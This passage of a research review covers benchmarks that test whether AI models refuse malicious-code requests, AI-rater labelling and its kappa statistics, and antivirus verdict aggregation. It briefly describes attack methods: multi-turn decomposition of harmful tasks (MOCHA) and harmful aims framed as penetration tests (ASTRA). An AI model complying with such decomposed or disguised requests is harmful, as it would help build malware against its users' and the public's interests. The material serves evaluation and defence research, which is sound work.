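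Using a conversation instead of a single request can make an even larger difference. MOCHA splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps spread over several messages, and one model's refusal rate was 54.1 points lower on these conversations than on single requests. Twelve of the thirteen corpora have no such conversations. Young and Moody point out that a model that refuses 80% of MalwareBench and 80% of CySecBench may not be refusing the same kinds of request in both. They want every corpus to include a breakdown of its contents, including how many requests use jailbreaks and how many are rewordings of others. If refusal rates were also reported for each part, readers could at least compare results for similar requests.

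### Sorting 3,133 requests with five AI raters

In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody tried to fix one of these problems, the mixing of requests for programs with requests for explanations. They built their set of requests in five steps:

1. They took the requests in RMCBench, AdvBench and CySecBench, plus MalwareBench's 320 original requests without the jailbreaks.
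2. They removed exact duplicates and filtered CySecBench for wording such as "write" or "develop", which cut it from 12,662 requests to 1,820. This left 3,133 requests in all.
3. Five AI models labelled each request "code" if it called for working software, or "knowledge" if it called for information in ordinary language. The raters were Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.
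4. Each request took the label that at least three of the five raters gave it, which produced 1,618 code requests and 1,515 knowledge requests.
5. A final check on length and quality removed 64 of the code requests, leaving 1,554. Young and Moody also kept 388 knowledge requests from AdvBench for comparison.

All five raters received the same instructions and eight worked examples, and had to answer in one word. Young and Moody had tried adding two more labels, "mixed" and "unclear", but the raters agreed less often, mostly because some called borderline requests mixed. Two labels are easier to work with, but some of the agreement in the final results must come from raters being unable to call a request unclear.

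The rule for borderline cases is also a convention. A request to create an algorithm for spreading false information went into the knowledge group because it called for an abstract procedure, not a program. Someone else could reasonably have put it in the other group.

The raters' kappa was 0.876, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.862 to 0.888. On a widely used scale, anything above 0.81 is "almost perfect" agreement. All five raters gave the same label to 2,170 of the 3,133 requests.

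### Checking the kappa

The figure of 0.876 covers only the 2,488 requests on which all five raters gave a valid answer. For the other 645, about a fifth of the set, at least one rater returned an error or an unusable answer. Gemini 3 Flash failed on 430 of them. Nobody knows whether the raters would have agreed as well on these requests.

The missing answers also weakened some of the labels. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* reports that every request reached the required three votes, but it also lists 98 requests for which two raters had failed or the majority was otherwise weaker. Some of these had only two votes for the winning label. A follow-up paper published later in May 2026 counts all 98 as ambiguous.

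For that follow-up, Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, expanded the set to 6,675 requests from eight corpora and used a new panel of five AI raters, all open-weight or available without a charge for each request. Kappa was lower this time, at 0.767. The authors put this down to harder requests, and partly to one rater, Nemotron-3-Super, that often disagreed with the others. Both panels labelled the original 3,133 requests, so their results can be set side by side:

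| Source | First panel: code / knowledge | Kappa, first panel | Kappa, second panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 320 / 0 | 1.000 | −0.006 |
| RMCBench | 473 / 0 | −0.001 | −0.012 |
| AdvBench | 130 / 390 | 0.942 | 0.910 |
| CySecBench | 695 / 1,125 | 0.775 | 0.664 |

MalwareBench appears to have gone from perfect agreement to none, although both panels labelled all 320 of its requests "code". The explanation is that the 1.000 is not a real result. In the first panel, every rater gave every MalwareBench request the same label. Observed agreement was therefore 1, but so was the agreement to expect by chance, because raters who only ever say "code" are bound to agree. The formula then gives

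kappa = (1 − 1) / (1 − 1) = 0/0

which is undefined. The paper calls the 1.000 "non-degenerate" and says that chance agreement was below 1, but that would require at least one "knowledge" label, and there were none. Some statistical software may simply return 1 in this situation.

If one rater had called one of the 320 requests "knowledge", kappa would have been calculable, but it would have been −0.0006 despite raw agreement of 99.9%. The second panel's kappa of −0.006 corresponds to about nine dissenting votes out of 1,600. The 1.000 and the −0.006 therefore come from nearly identical sets of labels, and neither measures how well the raters can tell code from knowledge.

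Young and Moody recognise this in the follow-up, where they treat the kappa between the two panels on MalwareBench as undefined. They propose reporting raw agreement alongside or instead of kappa when one label covers more than 95% of a corpus. This avoids a misleading kappa, but high raw agreement on such a lopsided set means little, as explained earlier. The final label was "code" for all 160 RedCode requests in the expanded set, with raw agreement of 85%, even though one rater dissented on 60 of them. To find out whether raters can tell two kinds of request apart, an evaluator has to give them a reasonable number of both.

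CySecBench is the best test of the labels because it has the most even mix of code and knowledge requests, and its requests are the hardest to sort. Its kappa is 0.775, which is fairly high but lower than the overall 0.876. Pooling sources that are nearly all code with one that is mostly knowledge raises the overall figure, because raters can easily tell those sources apart. About half of the 1,554 code requests came from RMCBench and MalwareBench, where the raters had almost nothing to decide. Another 632 came from CySecBench, so a large part of the final set has less certain labels.

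### Replacing the panel

The two panels gave the same label to 94.45% of the 3,133 requests. Kappa between the panels' majority labels was 0.952, excluding requests that either panel found ambiguous. Young and Moody argue that because the panels had no rater in common, the difference between code and knowledge must be real and not a quirk of certain models.

The two panels shared one rater, Qwen3-Coder-Next, which the follow-up describes as providing continuity with the first panel. GLM-5.1 replaced GLM-5, an earlier model from the same company, so three or four of the five raters were new, depending on whether GLM-5.1 counts. That is still a substantial change, and the high agreement suggests that the labels do not depend heavily on which models assign them. But both panels used the same instructions and examples, so their agreement shows that different models can apply this particular rule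 in much the same way. A differently worded rule might have divided the requests differently, and Young and Moody have not yet tested that.

The follow-up also shows how easy it is to raise kappa without improving the labels. Dropping Nemotron-3-Super would have raised kappa from 0.767 to 0.832, but Young and Moody kept the model because the requests on which it disagreed seemed to be really borderline. Without the model, 179 requests would have had no majority of three and become ambiguous.

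Young and Moody left the question of whether the distinction matters for how models behave to their companion study of thirteen coding models. That study is the source of the gap of 4.5 to 71.8 points mentioned earlier, but they still listed it as unpublished in May 2026. Nobody else can check the gap until the results for each model are available.

### Code requests and malicious requests

None of these kappas measures agreement about whether a request is malicious. The raters' instructions defined a code request as one for a script, a program or any other working software, so a request for a script that sorts holiday photographs would count. The labels "malicious" and "should be refused" came from the makers of the original corpora, and the five raters never reviewed them.

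This matters more for the expanded set, which contains 4,748 code requests. Of these, 1,993 (42%) come from ASTRA. According to Young and Moody, ASTRA's requests present a harmful aim as legitimate work, such as a penetration test or a compliance audit. As the previous section explained, whether a model should help with such work can depend on who is asking and who has authorised it. However, ASTRA is the only one of the corpora that includes a written explanation of the harm behind each request, which a second rater can agree or disagree with.

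Another 971 requests, or 20%, came from Scam2Prompt. They look like ordinary programming tasks and never mention a harmful purpose. Scam2Prompt selected them because they had led four models to write code containing the address of a scam website. The best response is surely to write the code without the scam address. A model that did so would help an innocent developer, but in a test that counts only refusals it would score as badly as a model that included the address. These requests are more like a test for accidental security flaws than a test of whether a model refuses to write malware.

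ASTRA and Scam2Prompt together make up more than three-fifths of the code requests in the expanded set, so it would be wise to report their refusal rates separately.

### The case for an all-AI panel

No human labelled any of the requests for either version of the set, so there is no human baseline to compare the AI raters with. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* argues that this is acceptable for several reasons. The raters came from different companies, which should make them less likely to share blind spots, and earlier research had found that a varied panel of models judges better than a single large one. Sorting requests into two groups is also a simple task, and AI and human raters tend to agree on such tasks. Using AI also spares people from reading large amounts of harmful material.

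The majority rule protects against mistakes that raters make independently, but not against mistakes they all make. If each of the five mislabelled a random tenth of the requests, the majority would be wrong on fewer than 1% of them. If all five mislabelled the same tenth, the majority would be wrong on 10%, but kappa would still be a perfect 1 because it measures only agreement among the raters.

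Using models from different companies makes shared mistakes less likely, but it is hard to say by how much. The two raters that agreed most closely on the first panel, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, come from different companies. They may both have usually been right, or they may have learned similar tendencies from similar training data. Only labels from outside the panel could show which explanation is correct.

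Young and Moody also cite a study by Movva, Koh and Pierson, who compared GPT-4's safety ratings of conversations with those of people. The correlation was 0.59, against 0.51 for the median human rater. In the paper on the prompt bank, they present this as evidence that AI raters can do about as well as people. In their review, they call the correlation "only" 0.59 and warn that an AI judge can differ substantially from a human one. Both readings are fair, but the study was about conversations, so it is weak evidence either way about sorting requests for code.

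Content filters can also stop AI raters from labelling requests, a problem that human raters mostly do not have. On the second panel, a filter run by the company hosting one of the models blocked 123 requests before the model could label them. Of these, 115 came from AdvBench, so the missing labels were concentrated among openly harmful requests, where a safety evaluation most needs reliable labels.

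In their review, Young and Moody make six recommendations to anyone building a new corpus:

- Decide in advance which requests will qualify.
- Have AI raters from several companies check the labels.
- Report Fleiss' kappa with a confidence interval.
- Use a shared set of malware categories.
- Publish a licence, a policy on access and a way to have material removed.
- Test some models on the corpus and publish the results with it.

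They offer these as proposals for the field to discuss, and most seem sensible. The weak point is the panel of AI raters, which they present as an answer to the lack of human baselines. Adding AI raters can show whether AI models agree with one another, but not whether they agree with people. Young and Moody's follow-up includes a plan to address this more directly by having two people label 300 requests drawn from all eight corpora. But the two people would also be sorting requests for code from requests for knowledge, so the makers of each corpus would still decide which requests are malicious.

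## Collecting verdicts from antivirus engines

An evaluator can upload a finished program to VirusTotal and get verdicts from dozens of antivirus engines, which isn't possible for a test request. But the verdicts conflict so often that two reasonable ways of interpreting them can produce sets of "malware" that differ fifteenfold in size.

### Two million Android apps

That figure comes from a 2016 study in which Hurier and colleagues collected about 2.1 million Android apps, 70% of them from Google Play. They obtained VirusTotal reports covering 66 engines for all but 54,151 apps, which were too large for the service. They then applied two labelling methods from earlier research to the same reports.

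Under the looser method, an app counts as malware if any engine flags it, which gave 689,209 malicious apps. The stricter method, mentioned earlier, drops anything labelled adware. It also uses only ten popular engines and keeps only apps that at least two of them flag. This left 44,615 apps, about 6% of the larger set.

Hurier and colleagues do not report how much each of the recipe's three steps contributed to the drop. The adware rule may account for much of it, since the most common label in the larger set was for a type of adware and made up 9% of all detections. If so, part of the drop comes from how the recipe defines malware.

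For comparison, the study also included a set of 1,248 malicious apps that other researchers had compiled and checked by hand:

| | Any engine flags it | Stricter recipe | Checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 689,209 | 44,615 | 1,248 |
| Balance between engines (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Apps that only one engine flagged | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Average share of engines flagging an app | 9% | 36% | 48% |
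| Average overlap between two engines (0 to 1) | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

The balance score, which Hurier and colleagues call "equiponderance", shows whether a few engines dominate the verdicts. To calculate it, they found the smallest group of engines that supplied half of all detections and doubled that group's share of the total number of engines. If every engine contributed equally, half the engines would supply half the detections and the score would be 1. In the largest set, nine of the 66 engines (about 13.5%) supplied as many detections as the other 57 combined, so the score is 0.27. At least one engine flagged no apps, while the engine with the most detections flagged 367,435, just over half of the apps that count as malware under the looser method.

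The next row, "exclusivity", is the share of apps in the set that only one engine flagged. In the largest set this was 31%, or more than 200,000 apps. The engines with the highest proportions of exclusive detections flagged relatively few apps. For each of the 21 engines that flagged the most apps, other engines confirmed at least 84% of its detections.

The overlap score is the number of apps that both engines flagged, divided by the total flagged by whichever engine flagged fewer. This measure is generous, because a pair gets a perfect score if one engine flags only ten apps and the other flags 300,000 that include those ten. Even so, only 12% of pairs scored above 0.8. The stricter recipe has a much higher average, but it includes only apps on which at least two of its ten engines agree, which guarantees some of that agreement.

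Nobody had checked the 689,209 apps independently, so these measures cannot show which engines were right. An app that only one engine flags may be a false alarm or malware that the other 65 missed. Hurier and colleagues point out that apps below a threshold can be new malware or malware that is hard to recognise. A strict rule for combining verdicts may leave mostly easy cases, and a malware detector tested on them will look better than it is. By analogy, a prompt corpus containing only requests that every rater called malicious would probably produce higher refusal rates than one that also included doubtful requests.

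*An Analysis of Android Malware* found similarly little overlap in 2.47 million malicious samples. The share of samples flagged by any two engines never exceeded 52%.

### Malware that experts had identified

Finding out which engines are wrong requires reference labels. *AV-Meter* (Mohaisen and Alrawi, 2014) used more than 12,000 malicious files that analysts at a commercial security service had identified by hand over 18 months. The analysts took each file apart, ran it in isolation, and assigned it to one of eleven malware families (groups of related programs, such as the banking trojan Zeus).

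On average, the 48 engines detected 59.1% of the malware. Every file was flagged by at least one engine, so none of the malware was unknown to the whole industry. In a typical pair of engines, both flagged about half of the Zeus files that either one flagged.

The 59.1% figure may overstate the vendors' performance. Some of the files were well over a year old when Mohaisen and Alrawi collected the verdicts, which gave the vendors time to learn about them. The eleven families also had well-established names, because the researchers left out malware they could not match to the vendors' labels. On the other hand, eleven families are a tiny fraction of those in circulation, and nearly half of the files came from two of them. The collection also contained no harmless programs, so the study could not measure false positives.

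### New files with known answers

Zhu and colleagues tested both kinds of error. Their main dataset contains 14,423 Windows files that users first uploaded to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. They chose the files so that about half were flagged by at least one engine that day. They then had VirusTotal rescan them daily until the end of September 2019, on all but 18 days, and analysed the verdicts of 65 engines. This produced more than 340 million verdicts, which mainly show how an engine's verdict on a file changes over time.

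The main collection has no reference labels, so Zhu and colleagues assembled another 356 files that they knew to be malicious or harmless. They made new malicious files by disguising the code of four known ransomware programs, because the engines had already seen famous malware. They then ran each file on an isolated machine to check that it still did its damage. They also disguised two harmless programs, since legitimate companies disguise code to protect their intellectual property. A program that a model has just written is also new to the engines, so this test is a closer comparison for an AI evaluation than the studies of older malware.

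| Test files | Number | How the engines did |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, disguised in one way | 60 | By the last day, 75% of engines caught nearly all of it |
| The same ransomware, disguised in another way | 60 | By the last day, 25% of engines caught nearly all of it |
| Harmless programs, disguised | 80 | About 75% of engines flagged at least one, and about 25% flagged more than 70% of them |
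| Harmless programs, not disguised | 156 | Almost no false positives |

Between 20% and 50% of the engines caught less than half of the malware. These engines may still have been designed to detect it, since 57 of the 65 engines advertise that they can detect ransomware.

The false positives are perhaps more worrying for anyone who uses the verdicts as labels. The engines flagged almost no ordinary harmless programs but many harmless programs that had been disguised, so Zhu and colleagues suspect that some engines treat disguise as a sign of malware. Such an engine would catch nearly all of the disguised ransomware without recognising any of it as ransomware. Some of the engines that never raised a false alarm hardly flagged anything, so a perfect record on the harmless files doesn't necessarily mean that an engine can tell them from malware.

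The exact percentages should be treated with caution because the 120 malicious files are versions of only four programs, and the 80 disguised harmless files are versions of only two. The test is effectively much smaller than it looks, as with reworded requests in a prompt corpus. It also covers only ransomware. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the set is limited and biased towards disguised files, and they use it to supplement the main collection.

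Some researchers try to avoid weak engines by trusting only those with a good reputation. Zhu and colleagues found ten papers that did this. None of them had a clear criterion, and their lists of engines differed. One paper relied on five engines, only two of which are among the ten in the strict recipe for Android apps. In the test on disguised files, reputation was a poor guide to accuracy. AVG, McAfee, Microsoft, Sophos and Symantec appear on such lists, and all five caught most of the malware but also flagged most of the harmless programs. Kaspersky, which researchers also trust, was among the best at telling malware from harmless programs, along with Jiangmin and Zillya.

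### Desktop and online versions

To measure how much the engines on VirusTotal differ from their desktop counterparts, Zhu and colleagues installed 36 vendors' desktop products on separate virtual machines and had each one scan the 356 files on four days. They disconnected the machines from the internet so that the products could not query the vendors' servers.

For all 36 vendors, the desktop and online versions disagreed on some files. On average, the two versions gave different verdicts on 25% of the first ransomware set, 29% of the second and 23% of the disguised harmless programs, but they never differed on the same programs undisguised. In the most extreme cases, ZoneAlarm, Tencent and Qihoo-360, the online versions caught most of the first ransomware set and the desktop versions caught none of it.

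The desktop versions were generally more cautious about flagging files. Compared with VirusTotal, their precision was higher for 26 of the 36 vendors and their recall was lower for 25. This fits VirusTotal's explanation that vendors often give it engines with stronger heuristics. When Zhu and colleagues reconnected the machines, 13 products changed some of their verdicts and the gap narrowed, but the desktop versions remained more cautious.

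For web pages, by contrast, a vendor's own scanner can detect threats that its scanner on VirusTotal misses. For *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019) built 36 fake login pages of the kind criminals use to steal passwords. They submitted the pages to VirusTotal and also directly to 18 vendors that offer their own scanners. Eight of these vendors' own scanners flagged at least one page that the same vendor's scanner on VirusTotal missed. Peng and colleagues suggest that vendors do not always give VirusTotal their latest blocklists.

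An antivirus engine's verdict on VirusTotal does not reliably show what the vendor's customers would see. An evaluator who wants to know whether an ordinary user's antivirus product would stop a program has to test that product.

### Why the engines disagree

Some disagreements are about definitions, as with Microsoft's and F-Secure's treatment of hacking tools. Vendors also differ in how many false alarms they will accept to catch more malware. *MH-1M* (2025), which introduces a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, describes some engines as aggressive and others as conservative. Two engines with the same evidence and the same definition can therefore give different verdicts on a borderline file.

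Engines also specialise. Avast-Mobile labelled all 14,423 of Zhu and colleagues' Windows files harmless for the whole study, presumably because its makers built it for phones. Counting it as one of 65 equal voters would add a "harmless" vote for every file, whatever the file contained. Vendors may also know about different malware. Mohaisen and Alrawi found that even engines that did well on most of the eleven families largely missed one or more, and that the missed families differed between engines. They thought vendors could fill many of the gaps by sharing information.

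Agreement between engines can also mislead, because their verdicts are not always independent. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that some vendors license another vendor's engine, belong to the same company as another vendor, or copy other vendors' results.

### Disagreement over names

An engine that flags a file also gives the threat a name, which may indicate what the program does or which family it belongs to. These names are hard to use for reporting separately on, say, ransomware and spyware, because vendors follow no common naming standard and agree on names even less than on whether a file is malicious.

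The 689,209 apps in Hurier and colleagues' largest set had 119,156 distinct labels. On average, only one to six of the 66 engines used the most common label for an app. Some of the differences are trivial variations in spelling, but an app's labels were only moderately similar even when the researchers allowed for partial matches. The engines disagreed more over names in the two smaller sets, where more of them agreed that the apps were malicious.

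*AV-Meter* compared the engines' family names with experts' labels and found that the names were often wrong. On average, an engine gave the correct family name 25.9% of the time for Zeus files and 6.4% of the time for files from JKDDoS, a less famous family. Many of the other labels were generic terms such as "trojan". McAfee used 2,248 different labels for a single family of 3,458 files.

Joyce and colleagues built a tool, ClarAVy, to extract the correct malware family name from antivirus engines' labels. It uses 934 handwritten rules to interpret the labels, identifies which names are aliases (Andromeda, Gamarue and Wauchos are the same family), and learns which engines tend to confuse which families. They tested it on two collections whose family names came from sources other than antivirus engines. It named the correct family 64% of the time on one and 57% on the other, much more often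 than the older tools they tested.

Better software cannot close much of the remaining gap. In the first collection, no engine gave the correct family name for 18.64% of the files, and only one engine gave it for another 11.53%. Joyce and colleagues say that vendors care more about detecting malware than naming it. If so, the engines' names are a weak basis for sorting files by type of malware, even where their verdicts are good enough to separate malicious files from harmless ones.

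### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Vendors update their engines constantly, so an engine's 2019 score is a poor reason to choose it today. The engines still often disagree. *AndroTruth* (2025), a collection of Android malware, takes its labels from experts' technical reports. More than 42 engines flagged even the hardest samples of its Cookiethief family, but some samples of its Gigabud family were not flagged by any engine.

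Attigah and Igbe (2026), in *MALET & Katalina*, found the same problem on Apple computers. The engines gave inconsistent verdicts on 143 of 185 structurally identical malicious files. Differences between vendors' definitions of malware cannot easily explain this inconsistency.

Attigah and Igbe also collected 44,457 Mac files that no engine had flagged. They looked for further evidence that these files were harmless, such as whether Apple had checked the program and whether a known developer had signed it, and were confident that 25,835 were. The other 42% are not necessarily malicious, but a researcher who treated "undetected" as "harmless" would have labelled them harmless without positive evidence.

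Antivirus engines now also scan add-ons for AI agents. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied 67,453 "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that teach an agent to do a task. Three scanners had checked each skill. One was VirusTotal, another searched for suspicious patterns in code and text, and the third, SkillSpector, used a language model to look for risky instructions and excessive permissions. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of all those studied.

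These figures can't be compared with those for antivirus vendors, because VirusTotal's seventy or so engines count here as a single scanner and the three scanners look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 skills that the registry finally classed as malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 7%. Among the skills classed as suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75%. These percentages should be read with care because the final classification came from an AI model that was given the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners detect different risks and that a registry should not rely on any one of them. An evaluator who runs both an antivirus scan and an AI judge on a model's code may find equally little overlap, and should check what each is meant to detect before treating the disagreements as errors.

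## Combining verdicts into one label

Researchers usually turn a file's antivirus verdicts into one label with a fixed threshold. Others set the threshold as a percentage of the engines, use only a hand-picked few, or fit a statistical model that gives more weight to reliable engines.

### Common practice

The 115 papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed appeared between 2008 and 2018. Of these, 22 did not clearly describe how they had processed the verdicts. The other 93 used the following methods, and some used more than one:

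| Method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Malicious if one engine flags it | 50 |
| Two to four flags | 9 |
| Five or more flags | 15 |
| A percentage of engines, below 50% | 4 |
| A percentage of engines, 50% or higher | 4 |
| A trusted set of engines | 10 |
| No combined label | 10 |

A one-flag rule catches new malware that only one vendor has recognised, but false alarms add up. Suppose that 65 engines each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files, independently. The chance that at least one engine flags a given harmless file is 1 − 0.99⁶⁵, or 48%. Requiring two flags cuts this to 14%, and requiring four cuts it to 0.4%. This drop in false alarms is the main argument for a threshold above one, which also tends to make labels steadier over time. However, the calculation only works if the engines make their mistakes independently.

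Percentage rules account for the number of engines, which varies between reports. For example, 30 flags are 50% of 60 engines but 60% of 50. *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* (2015) counted a file as harmless if no engine flagged it and as malware if at least 30% did, or 17 of about 55 engines. This rule did not label files between the two limits.

The choice of rule can decide the label. *Maat* (Salem, Banescu and Pretschner, 2020) describes an Android loan calculator and a second, nearly identical app. In April 2019 fewer than a fifth of the engines flagged either app. A one-flag rule would label both apps malware, and a 50% rule would label both harmless. Several well-known engines, including Kaspersky, McAfee and Microsoft, called them harmless. Salem and colleagues concluded that the second app was adware, so some of the engines may have disagreed about the definition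 of malware rather than about what the app did.

Using a trusted set of engines at least excludes those unsuited to the files, such as phone scanners when the files are Windows programs. But the best set varies with the files. Salem and colleagues looked for engines that labelled at least 90% of apps correctly in four overlapping collections of Android apps. Eleven engines qualified on one collection of 100 apps that the researchers had labelled by hand, and 37 qualified on another. However, 90 of the 100 apps in the second collection were harmless, so an engine that never flagged anything would have qualified on it. Only five engines qualified on all four collections.

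A vendor may also have earned its reputation with a different product from the one VirusTotal runs. BitDefender is one of the ten engines in the strict recipe for Android apps described earlier. Salem and colleagues tested ten malicious apps and found that BitDefender missed all of them on VirusTotal, which was running a version made for Windows. BitDefender's own Android app detected seven.

### Thresholds on files of known status

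Zhu and colleagues tested different thresholds on their 120 disguised ransomware files, combined with either the 156 ordinary harmless files or the 80 disguised ones. They tried all 65 engines, then only the nine that earlier papers on Windows malware had named as trustworthy:

| Harmless files | All 65 engines | Nine trusted engines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Thresholds of 2 to 15 gave good precision and recall | Thresholds of 1 or 2 worked best; requiring all nine lost half of the malware |
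| Disguised | Only thresholds of about 45 to 55 gave over 95% precision, and they caught about half of the malware | Precision above 90% also cost about half of the malware |

When the harmless files are disguised, a threshold of 33 of the 65 engines, a bare majority, is too low to reach 95% precision. A threshold of 40, the highest Zhu and colleagues mention finding in their survey, is also too low.

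The 95% precision also depends on the makeup of the test set, in which 60% of the files were malicious. With the same error rates on a set that was only 10% malicious, precision would fall to about 60%.

The good results for thresholds of 2 to 15 also need caution, because all of the malware in that test was disguised and none of the harmless files were. An engine that flagged every disguised file and nothing else would have had a perfect score. Neither test included new, undisguised malware, which is probably the closest match to a malicious program that a model has just written in plain code.

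The four original ransomware programs were undisguised, and developers had already had time to update their engines to detect them. Of the 65 engines, 49 flagged one program, 52 flagged another, and 56 flagged each of the other two. A threshold of 55 engines would still have missed the first two.

Zhu and colleagues advise against a small threshold when harmless files may be disguised, and suggest it might be better to use only engines that handle disguised files well. That is sensible, but their list of such engines comes from the same small test.

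### Six engines, possibly one opinion

A threshold treats every flag as a separate piece of evidence. To check whether this is reasonable, Zhu and colleagues compared the engines' daily verdicts on the 14,423 Windows files in their main collection. For each pair of engines, they split the two histories of a file into seven-day blocks. They then scored how closely the blocks matched, using the number of changes in each direction and the longest unbroken run of each verdict. After averaging the scores over all the files, they grouped the most similar engines. Sixteen of the 65 fell into five groups:

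| Engines | Connection that Zhu and colleagues identify |
|---|---|
| Ad-Aware, BitDefender, Emsisoft, ESET-NOD32, GData, MicroWorld-eScan | None given |
| Cyren, McAfee, McAfee-GW-Edition, Microsoft | Two are from McAfee |
| Avast, AVG | The companies merged in 2016 |
| Kaspersky, ZoneAlarm | ZoneAlarm uses Kaspersky's engine |
| K7AntiVirus, K7GW | Same company |

Pairs of engines in the group of six had nearly identical histories on an average of 14,147 files, or 98% of the collection. All six together may have matched on somewhat fewer files.

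Suppose a researcher sets a threshold of five, and a file has flags from these six engines and no others. A second file has flags from five engines with no known connection:

| | First file | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 6 | 5 |
| Label at a threshold of five | Malicious | Malicious |
| Flags if the six similar engines count as one | 1 | 5 |
| Label at a threshold of five | Not malicious | Malicious |

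The first file has more flags but possibly much less evidence against it. If the six engines' flags amount to one independent verdict, the file would not reach even a threshold of two.

When engines copy each other's verdicts, combining them can produce far more false alarms, as it can when AI raters share mistakes. If each of the six engines independently flagged 10% of harmless files, at least five would flag about one harmless file in 18,000. If they all copied one engine's verdict, they would flag one in ten.

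Similar histories do not prove that engines share their mistakes, because two engines that were always right would also have identical histories. The timing of changes is better evidence. Zhu and colleagues show one file on which five of six engines changed their verdicts on the same days, and only ESET-NOD32 differed. Vendors working separately could hardly do that by chance, although they might all be reacting to the same outside information.

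Zhu and colleagues also looked for engines that follow others by counting how often one engine changed its verdict on a file within a week of another engine making the same change. AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure often followed other engines. This does not show that they copied, since some vendors may react more slowly to a shared blocklist. Copying would be easy, though, because VirusTotal's results are public. Krisiloff points out in *Measure Twice, Quarantine Once* that this creates a feedback loop in which engines can learn from one another.

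Zhu and colleagues recommend treating the verdicts of closely matched engines as "redundant votes" and giving them less weight. For example, each engine in the group of six could get a sixth of a vote. If each of the five groups shared one vote, the 65 engines would have 54 votes in total. The groups would need checking for each type of file, because in a smaller test on Android apps, ESET-NOD32 was no longer in the group of six, and some of the engines that had followed others on Windows files now led them.

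### Treating the true label as unknown

Reducing the weight of redundant votes does not help with engines that are simply unreliable. Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues (2015), in *Better Malware Ground Truth*, used a statistical model to estimate how far to believe each engine. It treats a file's true label as a hidden fact that influences all of the verdicts. Nobody has to tell the model which files are malicious. In outline, it works as follows:

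1. Start with a rough guess at how often each engine misses malware and how often it raises a false alarm.
2. Use these error rates to calculate the probability that each file is malicious.
3. Use those probabilities in place of the true labels to make a better estimate of each engine's error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures settle.

Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation. The second step combines the verdicts with Bayes' rule:

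odds that the file is malicious = starting odds × Π [ P(verdict | malicious) / P(verdict | harmless) ]

The symbol Π means that the fractions for all the engines are multiplied together. If an engine flags 80% of malicious files and 1% of harmless ones, its flag multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by 80. If another engine flags 90% of malicious files and 45% of harmless ones, its flag only doubles the odds. Six flags from engines of the second kind multiply the odds by 64, which is less than one flag from the first engine, but an ordinary threshold would give the six flags six times as much weight.

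Kantchelian and colleagues tested the model on 279,327 files that had first appeared on VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. It was consistently more accurate than every rule that only required a certain number of flags. The correct answers came from information that became available later. Zhu and colleagues object that the study had no real ground truth for its malware and assumed that VirusTotal's labels settle after four weeks. If the later labels were wrong, a model could score well by predicting those errors.

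The more serious objection is that the model assumes the engines' verdicts are independent. Suppose each engine in the group of six flags 80% of malicious files and 10% of harmless ones, so that one flag multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by 8. If a tenth of all files are malicious, one flag raises the probability from 10% to 47%. Six independent flags would multiply the odds by 8⁶, or 262,144, and raise the probability above 99.99%. But if the six engines always give the same verdict, the correct figure is still 47%.

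The third step can make this worse. Engines that always agree have a large influence on the estimated labels, and the model then uses the same labels to estimate how accurate those engines are. Shared mistakes may therefore make them look reliable. *AndroTruth* warns of a similar problem with tools that combine malware family names, which may pass on an error that several engines share instead of correcting it.

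Du, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth*, identify three other assumptions in the model. The first is that around half of the files are malicious, and the second is that engines raise few false alarms but miss a lot of malware. The third is that an engine is equally likely to flag any harmless file, and equally likely to miss any malicious one. The disguised files violate this third assumption. Many engines flagged harmless programs only when they were disguised, so a single false positive rate cannot describe those engines.

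Du and colleagues developed another method that drops the assumptions about how much malware there is and which errors are common. They kept the other two, including independence, and used them to work out when a simple majority vote is reliable. If n engines each miss a share p of malicious files, the chance that at least half of them flag a malicious file is:

Σ C(n, k) × (1 − p)ᵏ × pⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from n/2 (rounded up) to n

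Here k is the number of engines that flag the file, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k engines from n. A majority vote among five engines would catch 94% of malware if each engine catches 80%, but only 32% if each catches 40%, which is worse than any one engine alone. Du and colleagues conclude that a majority vote among 20 or more engines is almost perfect if each misses less than 20% of malware, and useless if each misses half or more.

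A majority vote of antivirus engines would probably have missed many of the hand-checked malicious Android apps in the study by Hurier and colleagues, because on average only 48% of engines flagged each app. Du and colleagues found no engine in their VirusTotal data with false positive and false negative rates both below 10%.

### Using a few reliable labels

Combining verdicts is easier when some of the files already have reliable labels. Kantchelian and colleagues also tried logistic regression, a standard method that learns a weight for each engine from labelled examples. With as few as 100 randomly chosen examples, it caught 80% of malware while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless files. The best fixed threshold caught 60% at the same false positive rate. On 10,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless files, logistic regression would find 2,000 more malicious files than the threshold, with the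 same ten false alarms.

Logistic regression doesn't need the engines to be independent. If two engines always give the same verdict, it can split the weight between them. However, 100 examples are not many for estimating the weights of dozens of engines.

Salem and colleagues built a more elaborate system, Maat, for Android apps. It trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each apply a series of checks to a VirusTotal report, such as whether a particular engine flagged the app. The training set had 24,553 malicious and 24,162 harmless apps. They then tested the system on the two sets of 100 hand-labelled apps mentioned above, which together contained 34 malicious apps.

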